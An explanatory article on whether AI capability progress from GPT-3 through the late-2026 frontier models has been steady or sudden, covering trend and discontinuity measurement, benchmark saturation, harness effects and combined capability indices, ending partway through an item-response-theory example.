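# Has AI progress been steady or sudden? GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the models since

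## What would count as steady, faster or sudden progress

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict vast amounts of existing text. Later stages shape its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which software or people score the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Since then, OpenAI and its main competitors, Anthropic and Google, have released stronger models every few months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which had learned, largely through RL, to work through a problem at length before answering.

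Whether progress has been steady depends on how the frontier changes over time. The frontier at any date is the best score that any model has reached by then, so it can rise or stay flat but never fall. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is useful until saturation, when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them.

Everyday words for progress don't help much in telling steady improvement from sudden improvement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" when the company released it on 3 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). He may be right, but if models improved at an even pace and a company released a flagship every eighteen months, each flagship would also look like a leap beside the last one.

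### Four patterns

Suppose the frontier stands at 100 on a scale of ability and has been climbing by 12 points a year. If that rate stays constant, the frontier will reach 124 in two years and 220 in ten. A trend break is a date after which progress continues at a different rate. If the rate doubles, the frontier will reach 148 in two years and 340 in ten. A discontinuity is a single step well above what the earlier trend predicted. If one model lifts the frontier 6 points above the old line and the old rate then resumes, the frontier will reach 130 in two years and 226 in ten. On a plateau, the frontier stays near 100 however many models come out.

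After ten years the discontinuity hardly matters. It is worth half a year of ordinary progress, while the doubled rate has added 120 points. But the two cases look the same on release day. One surprising model is therefore weak evidence that everything now moves faster, though if it is the first model of a faster trend, anyone who dismisses it as a fluke will be badly wrong within a few years. Plateaus are also hard to recognise early, because the frontier is flat between any two records and a few months without a new one are normal.

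### Measuring a jump

The usual way to measure a jump is to ask how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. If the same scale has been rising by 12 points a year, the trend predicts a gain of 2 points in two months. If a new model instead beats the last record by 8 points after two months, that gain equals eight months of progress at the old rate, so the model is six months ahead of trend.

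AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of past technologies, uses the same calculation on a longer timescale. In its example, a technology has been improving by two units a year and had reached 600 units at the last data point. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

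Because this measure subtracts elapsed time, a big release after a long gap does not count as a jump. If the 8-point gain had come after eight months instead of two, the discontinuity would be zero. A company that holds back a finished model for half a year can produce both the gap and the large gain without any change in the pace of its research.

The answer also depends on the old rate, which is an estimate. If the true trend were 8 points a year, the same model would be ten months ahead; at 16 points a year, it would be four months ahead. When earlier records scatter widely around the trend line, a point some way above it is not surprising. AI Impacts therefore called a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. One jump did not change the rate the group expected in future, but after two in a row the researchers usually treated the trend as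 broken and started a new, faster one.

More data allows a better test than a rule of thumb. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared eight candidate curves on four measures of AI ability. The candidates included a single straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve can closely fit any past data, the researchers fitted each curve to only the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

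The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures, and a single straight line did best on the fourth. Several other accelerating curves did about as well as the pair on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up in that analysis is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of speed-up. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep, so a discontinuity and a trend break can happen together.

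### Why the scale decides the answer

All of this depends on choosing a sensible vertical axis. A quantity that doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32) makes a curve that gets steeper and steeper on a plain axis, where equal distances stand for equal additions. It makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The same is true of anything that grows by a constant percentage, so people can truthfully call such growth either explosive or steady.

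The choice of axis affects how large a step looks. If a quantity doubles every year, the move from 16 to 32 adds as much on the plain axis as all the growth from zero to 16, and the next doubling will again match all the growth before it. The latest step therefore always looks like the largest so far. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI took logarithms of time horizons before looking for a speed-up, so in its analysis a "constant rate" means a constant doubling time, and acceleration means that the doubling time has shortened.

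Benchmark scores bend in another way, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If *x* is the log-odds, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose a model's ability rises by one of these units every six months. Each step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Here are the resulting scores on this test and on a second test that is two units harder.

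| Months | Log-odds on the first test | Score on the first test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 2% |
| 6 | −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 18 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 24 | 2 | 88% | 50% |

Ability rises at a constant rate, but the score follows an S-shaped curve. Someone who watches the first test only during the first year sees gains of 15 and then 23 points and reports acceleration, while someone who starts at month 12 sees gains of 23 and then 15 and reports a slowdown. Over that same second year, the harder test appears to improve suddenly, from 12% to 50%. Scores are even more misleading near the ends of the curve, where the climb from 1% to 12% takes about sixteen months at this rate, as does the climb from 88% to 99%.

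A score that flattens near the top of a benchmark may reflect a real plateau, and a sudden rise from near zero may reflect a real discontinuity, but the benchmark alone is poor evidence of either.

### The objection that ability has no natural units

The obvious fix is to invert the S-curve by converting scores to something like log-odds, then combine many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, works broadly like this. But every such scale faces a serious objection, which affects whether progress can be called steady or sudden.

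To say that progress sped up, we need a scale on which a point means the same amount everywhere. A degree of temperature, unlike an exam mark, is the same step at 5 and at 50. If one pupil goes from 40 to 60 and another from 75 to 95, both gain 20 marks, but we can't tell from the marks whether they learned equal amounts of mathematics. Converting marks to log-odds doesn't solve this, because the log-odds curve is a convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Strictly, the scores establish only the order of the models, so stretching some parts of the axis and squeezing others can turn a straight line into a bend without changing the ranking.

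Even a perfect scale for answering test questions would not show how that skill relates to the ability people care about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. A ten-point gain on an index may make a large or small difference to how useful a model is in an office.

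Benchmark designers also write new tests to separate current models, and users drop old tests as they saturate. If a given improvement raises scores more on the newer tests, or if those tests emphasize skills that developers have recently been training for, the chart can show frontier progress speeding up even if the underlying rate has not changed.

This problem almost entirely undermines statements such as "the step from one model to the next was twice as large as the step before", unless the speaker names the scale and means only that scale. It mostly doesn't affect the ranking of models or dates. If competitors took nine months to match a model's score on a given test, relabeling the axis doesn't change that. A figure like "six months ahead of trend" is partly affected, because it is in units of time but depends on an assumption about the shape of the trend. Agreement between scales helps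 somewhat, and helps more when the scales don't share tests, since scales made from overlapping tests can share a distortion.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

If discontinuities were nearly unknown in the history of technology, we would want strong evidence before concluding that AI had one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which was motivated by interest in AI, examined how common they are and whether anything predicts them. Its contributors gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching images for abrupt graphs. For each case they took up, they looked for a measurable quantity with usable historical data, extended its past trend as a straight line or as steady percentage growth, and recorded every jump that put it more than ten years ahead of that trend. They classed jumps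 of more than a hundred years as large.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends. Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities, and another five caused robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events were at least ten years off the best-guess trend line, but the past trends were so unclear that this was not obviously remarkable.

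The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is one of the ten. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, in around 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years, but those improvements didn't count towards the Atlantic record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. A model's score on a long task could jump in the same way if the model improves steadily at each step but scores nothing until it can complete all the steps in sequence.

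Another entry on the list shows how much the assumed curve matters. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of trend if one assumes a straight line or steady percentage growth. But the Royal Navy ships used for comparison had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and extending that curve shrinks the discontinuity to about 11 or 13 years.

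Grace also noticed that discontinuities tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change of rate at some point, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which a known superconductor carried current without resistance rose from about 30 kelvin to over 90 in 1987, and to around 125 by 1988. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a surprising AI model should make us expect faster progress afterwards, though not with certainty.

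These findings don't give a base rate that applies directly to AI. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but the researchers had looked for trends that jumped, so Grace treats that figure as an upper bound at best. In addition, a single person judged which jumps were robust. Discontinuities were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in the other measures (4.6 per trend against 0.7). This is a mild reason to expect more jumps on narrow tests of AI than on broad ones.

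The two AI trends in the collection had fairly small jumps. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people remember as a revolution, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The study's ten-year threshold is demanding for language models, whose whole record since GPT-3 is shorter than that. A six-month jump would fall far short of the threshold but could still matter a good deal to people planning around the next model.

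### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected AI progress to be continuous, for roughly economic reasons. He argued that many developers work on any valuable capability and take each improvement as they find it, so before anyone builds a system that does a job very well, someone will have built one that does it slightly worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the dispute, quotes the two main reasons for expecting them. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The other is the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do. In the quoted passage, this gap only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold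 in general intelligence. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for useful abilities. The two disagree about whether a small change to a system can unlock a large ability that all this earlier effort had missed. Progress can be continuous and still very fast, so the dispute is not about speed as such, a distinction the same essay tries to make precise. Smooth trends since 2020 fit Christiano's view better, but they do not refute Yudkowsky's, because a threshold could still lie ahead.

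### The main models and their dates

The newest record-holder on the ECI is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the widely available version of a model whose less restricted form, Claude Mythos 5.2, goes only to approved organisations. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against 169 for the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra. They noted that this was above the trend but "just one data point". Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier estimated Astra's score at 166. Comparing Fable 5.2 with that older estimate would give a gain of 8 points instead of 5.

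OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Whether it took the record depends on the test. It came second to Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but first on the benchmark of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

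| Model | Developer | Released | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | June 2020 | Start of the period |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | GPT-3's successor, after GPT-3.5 |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview) | First reasoning model |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | OpenAI's flagship of 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Forerunner of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models |
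| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | ECI record until November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | New ECI record at release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | One of the top two on the ECI, with Fable 5.2 |

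## Test scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to later models

Almost no single test is suitable for comparing the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By the time GPT-5 came out, models scored close to the maximum on any test that GPT-3 could partly answer, and GPT-3 would have scored near zero on most tests that were still hard for GPT-5. So people compare each model with its predecessor on the tests current at the time, and then disagree about whether a 30-point gain on one test is a bigger improvement than a 50-point gain on another.

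### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Most accounts of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 start from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, so it leaves out the earlier gains from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

| Test | Content | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
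| HumanEval | Short programming tasks in Python | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM-8K | School mathematics problems | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | School science questions | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6% | 87.5% |

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 came in two steps, with GPT-3.5 in between. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in 2020, GPT-3 got about 44% of the questions right, where guessing among four options gives 25%. When Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced HumanEval in 2021, GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-4 scored about 42 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and 67 points higher on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 had already gained 26 of those points on MMLU and 48 on HumanEval.

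The largest gain in the table, 35 points on GSM-8K, is also the least trustworthy. OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pre-training data. It also had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before answering, while the table lists only ordinary prompting for GPT-3.5. Some of the gain must come from greater ability, but we can't tell from these figures how much is due to ability and how much to the better prompt and the benchmark's training data.

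The rise in HumanEval scores from 48% for GPT-3.5 to 67% for GPT-4 overstates the improvement between the models. The same OpenAI table lists 65.8% for GPT-3.5 combined with CodeT, a method in which the model writes many solutions along with its own tests, and software picks the solution that agrees best with them. With this extra software and many runs per problem, the older model came within about one point of GPT-4. GPT-4 needed only one attempt, which is still a real improvement for anyone using it.

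OpenAI also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a range of exams written for people, and the gains were very uneven. On Advanced Placement calculus, a university-level course for American school pupils, the grade rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. On the two Advanced Placement English exams and the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate admissions, the score did not rise. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode, while GPT-3.5 solved none. When people compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts without knowing which was which, they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them.

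Outsiders couldn't easily check the exam results because OpenAI had not released its question sets. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) describes a small independent test using a university algorithms exam. GPT-4 scored 24 out of 40 points, 3.5 more than GPT-3.5 and about the same as the average student. This was only one exam, and the grader knew which answers were GPT-4's. Still, the 17% improvement seems hard to reconcile with the best-known number from GPT-4's launch.

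### How the bar-exam result shrank

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and that this put it around the 90th percentile of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. The rise of about 80 percentile points was larger than on any other exam OpenAI tried.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report gives no source for this one. The figure matches a chart for the February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score is about 264 in February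 and about 282 in July, so the same score is above a much larger share of candidates in February.

GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile of the July candidates. Martínez then used official averages to estimate the distribution of first-time candidates' scores, assuming a bell curve, and placed GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile among people who had passed (his table has 45th), and only the 15th on the essays. He also reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half, but questioned how the original team had graded the essays.

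The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His case against comparing GPT-4 with February test-takers still seems strong, since the group that makes a score look best is a poor default. But GPT-4 passed whichever group it is compared with. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives its score as 297, one point below OpenAI's figure but above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. GPT-3.5 would have failed by a wide margin.

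Percentiles also distort the pace of improvement, much as the S-curve of test scores does. Most candidates score near the middle, so a model can jump from the bottom tenth to the top tenth while its own score rises steadily.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its reasoning model o3 had reached 93% on MMLU and the smaller o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, so these tests had almost no room left to show another large gain. Epoch AI therefore compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 on harder tests that people were citing by then, including MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics problems; GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions; and a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each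 on the tests of its own period.

Epoch rightly called its own method "naive". Its researchers chose tests that the older model scored poorly on, to capture the progress people had perceived, and this made a large gain very likely. Any test that starts near 10% and ends near 90% will show a gain of about 80 points, whether the underlying improvement took one year or five, so two large gains are little evidence of which improvement was larger.

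The researchers also measured gains in raw percentage points, which understate progress near the top of a test. And they couldn't find scores on every test for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. They instead used a June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and GPT-4 Turbo, a more substantial update from April 2024, for the mock AIME. These later versions were probably better than the March 2023 one, so the true gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 was probably somewhat larger than Epoch measured.

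GPQA Diamond covers more of the period than most tests, so its scores can show the pace of gains as well as their size. In figures collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus scored 47% in February 2024 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The next table converts these scores into monthly gains in three ways. The log-odds columns use the scale from the previous section, and the last column also allows for the quarter of the questions that a model would get right by guessing.

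| Period | Points per month | Log-odds per month | Log-odds per month, allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to February 2024 | 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| February 2024 to July 2025 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| July 2025 to September 2026 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In raw points, progress sped up and then almost stalled. In plain log-odds, the pace nearly doubled and then eased off. After adjusting for guessing, the speed-up mostly disappears and only a mild slowdown remains. Errors in the answer key could also affect the slowdown. If the key were wrong on 3% of the questions, a perfect model would score about 97%, and measuring the distance to that ceiling would turn the slowdown in the plain log-odds column into a speed-up. Scores near the top of a benchmark are therefore poor evidence of a change of pace, because a few faulty questions can reverse the result.

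### One measure that reaches back to GPT-3

The only long comparison in Epoch's analysis uses time horizons estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Epoch AI reported that the 50% time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That looks like a slowdown until one allows for the time between releases, which was about 33 months in the first case and 29 in the second. The number of doublings in a gain is its logarithm to base 2, so

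doubling time = months between releases / log₂(gain)

GPT-3 to GPT-4: 33 / log₂(36) = 33 / 5.17 ≈ 6.4 months

GPT-4 to GPT-5: 29 / log₂(25) = 29 / 4.64 ≈ 6.2 months

The estimated pace is almost exactly the same for both steps. It is slightly faster for the second, but the estimates are too rough for such a small difference to mean anything. The result is fairly robust to large errors, because doubling a ratio adds only one doubling to the total. GPT-5's doubling time would have been about 5.1 months if its gain had really been 50-fold, and about 8 months if it had been only 12.5-fold.

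Errors of that size are possible. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in October 2025, gave the best time horizon as of that August as a little over two hours. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* now lists 3 hours 23 minutes for GPT-5, after METR revised its set of tasks. The revision also changed other models' values, so dividing GPT-5's new figure by GPT-4's old one would be misleading. The 36-fold and 25-fold gains come from the older measurements.

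A more serious limit is that the calculation uses only three models, so it gives only the average pace of each step, which can hide a change of pace partway through. Suppose the time horizon doubled every 8 months from GPT-4's release until o1 came out in September 2024, and the rest of the 25-fold gain came in the next 11 months. The doubling time in those 11 months would be about 4.6 months, but the average over the whole step would still be 6.2 months. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was not uniquely large, but we can't use it to tell whether progress sped up between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

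### How release names mislead

OpenAI chooses its version numbers, and an increase of one doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. It released GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-4o, o1, o3 and several other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Whether GPT-5 looked like a leap therefore depended on which model someone had been using just before.

A table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) shows this well. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which answers directly, and o3, a reasoning model, in the same week of April 2025. The table's tests include Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions; SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix problems in real software; and τ²-bench telecom, a simulated customer-service job.

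| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4% | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% |

On the first four tests, o3 had already achieved between 71% and 88% of the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-5's AIME score was double GPT-4.1's but six points higher than o3's. The customer-service test is an exception, since more than half of the gain came with GPT-5, but on the airline version of the same benchmark GPT-5 scored slightly below o3.

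GPT-5's strength also varies widely with how much reasoning users choose to have it do before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that GPT-5 set a new record on its index of combined tests at the "High" setting but scored near the level of GPT-4.1 at "Minimal", so changing the setting could remove most of a generation's progress.

Later model names are no more reliable as a guide to the size of an update. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in September 2026, its own table showed the score on the Artificial Analysis index rising only 0.3 points, from 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Eleven weeks later GPT-6.2 Astra, whose name suggests a minor update, gained 5 points on a newer version of the index, and GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the index changed,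 but the names still don't indicate which update added more. GPT-6 Astra did make very large gains on particular tests, which its 0.3-point rise on the index does not reflect.

Another drawback of following only OpenAI's numbered models is that a large gain over the company's previous model can be a small gain, or none, over the best model from any company. At its release, GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the 136 models that Epoch AI tracked, but it didn't hold every record. Epoch lists it at 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and lists Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier, at 16%. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, noted the same result and judged GPT-5's advance on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, to be in line with the trend.

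### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra have more tests in common than the earlier pairs of models. In the next table, the GPT-5 scores come from Epoch AI and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from OpenAI, which reported the model's best result across reasoning settings. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, and "v2" is a corrected version.

| Test | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
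|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 66% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10% | 95.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 22% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 86% | 96.0% |

The gains on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath are larger in raw points than any in the GPT-4 table, and they took 13 months instead of the 33 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They do not necessarily mean that this was the biggest step, because GPT-5 started low on both tests and GPT-6 Astra finished near the top, which makes the gains close to the largest possible on a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5 already scored 86%, the two models are only 10 points apart. Scores on all four tests are now near the maximum, so none of the tests will be much use for measuring the next generation.

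The table omits Humanity's Last Exam because the models were tested under different conditions. GPT-5 scored 24.8% without tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with them, so the difference reflects both a better model and the use of tools. A model can look like a leap on one test and still trail rivals released within months of it on another. With tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 74.2%, according to an Anthropic figure repeated in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

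### From launch to near saturation

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Between those dates, Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers and replaced the Tier 4 set with a corrected set of 43. Correcting a faulty answer key can raise scores without any change in the models, because correct solutions are no longer marked wrong.

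GPT-5, released only a month after the launch, gives some idea of how much this matters. It scores 22% on the corrected set. The difference between 5% and 22% probably comes partly from GPT-5's improvement and partly from the new set, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed. The like-for-like rise, from 22% to 97.6%, is still very large, though it didn't come all at once. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol is already at 83.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%. The set has so few problems that each is worth more than two points, so GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by about four problems.

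Smaller changes to a task set can also matter. OpenAI left 23 of the 500 tasks out of its SWE-bench Verified scores because they didn't run reliably on its systems. If GPT-5 had failed all of them, its score would have been 71.5% instead of 74.9%. OpenAI left out the same tasks for o3, so the comparison between its two models is fair, but another company's model tested on all 500 could score three points lower for reasons unrelated to ability.

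Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose about as quickly as those on FrontierMath. In June 2025 new models from OpenAI and Google scored 5%, and in July Grok 4 reached 16%. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 was at 85.0% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September, and the highest score Epoch AI now lists is 96%. The middle of the S-curve, from 16% to 85.0%, took about nine months. After that, even a large improvement could add only a few points, and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.5 points.

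GPT-6 Astra's result on the next test in the same series, ARC-AGI-3, looked like a sudden jump. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind these puzzles, released the test in March 2026. It is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Models are scored on whether they finish and how few actions they need. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

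According to ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, the best frontier model scored 0.5% at release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July. GPT-6 Astra received two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Both scores are genuine, and they differ because of the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at each reasoning setting, and they differ greatly.

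| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. The adapter also made the model cheaper and faster to run. On the runs that the model solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter cut the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, by 49%.

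GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is about 70 points higher than Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. Under the shared harness, the gap between the models is 32.5 points. The other 37 points came from running the same model in a different harness. OpenAI's launch table lists the 99.9% beside the older models' scores and mentions the different harness in a footnote.

The 99.9% is still a real result. A model has to understand a game to solve it, even with a harness, and people who use GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's products get this kind of memory. ARC Prize reports both scores because one compares models under the same minimal conditions and the other measures how well a model performs with the tools its maker built for it. It argues that a future general intelligence should manage under the minimal conditions too. The 62.7% is the better measure of progress over time,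 because Claude Opus 5 had no adapter of its own and might have gained just as much from one.

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as a discontinuity on this test depends on which of its scores is used. On the log-odds scale, the frontier rose by about 1.1 units a month between March and late July. The rise from 30.2% to 62.7% took about six weeks, a rate of roughly 1.0 unit a month, which puts GPT-6 Astra almost exactly on the earlier trend. The rise from 30.2% to 99.9% equals about seven months of progress at the earlier rate, which puts it more than five months ahead of the trend.

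Neither result deserves much weight, because a trend drawn through two points is weak evidence and small differences in score near 0.5% and 99.9% produce large differences in log-odds. ARC Prize, which studied the individual games as well as the scores, called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but said it was not claiming the model was a general intelligence. In the adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to remain hard for AI even after models could finish the games. The efficiency result is more impressive than the jump to 99.9%, but it comes from a single family of puzzles with fixed rules and clear goals.

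## Indices that combine many tests into one scale

A benchmark usually saturates within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test can cover the whole period from GPT-3 to the models of 2026. But the useful lives of tests overlap, and many models have taken both an old test on which they score near the top and a new one on which they score near the bottom. Their scores on both make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, uses such links to put all models on one scale.

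### How overlapping tests give one scale

The method is a form of item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates from the same set of answers. For each pair of a model and a test, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is the test's discrimination, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If its ability is one unit higher, it should score 73% on a test with a discrimination of 1, and 95% on a test with a discrimination of 3. In log-odds the formula becomes a straight line:

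log-odds = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

Suppose three models produce these scores on two tests.

| Model | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

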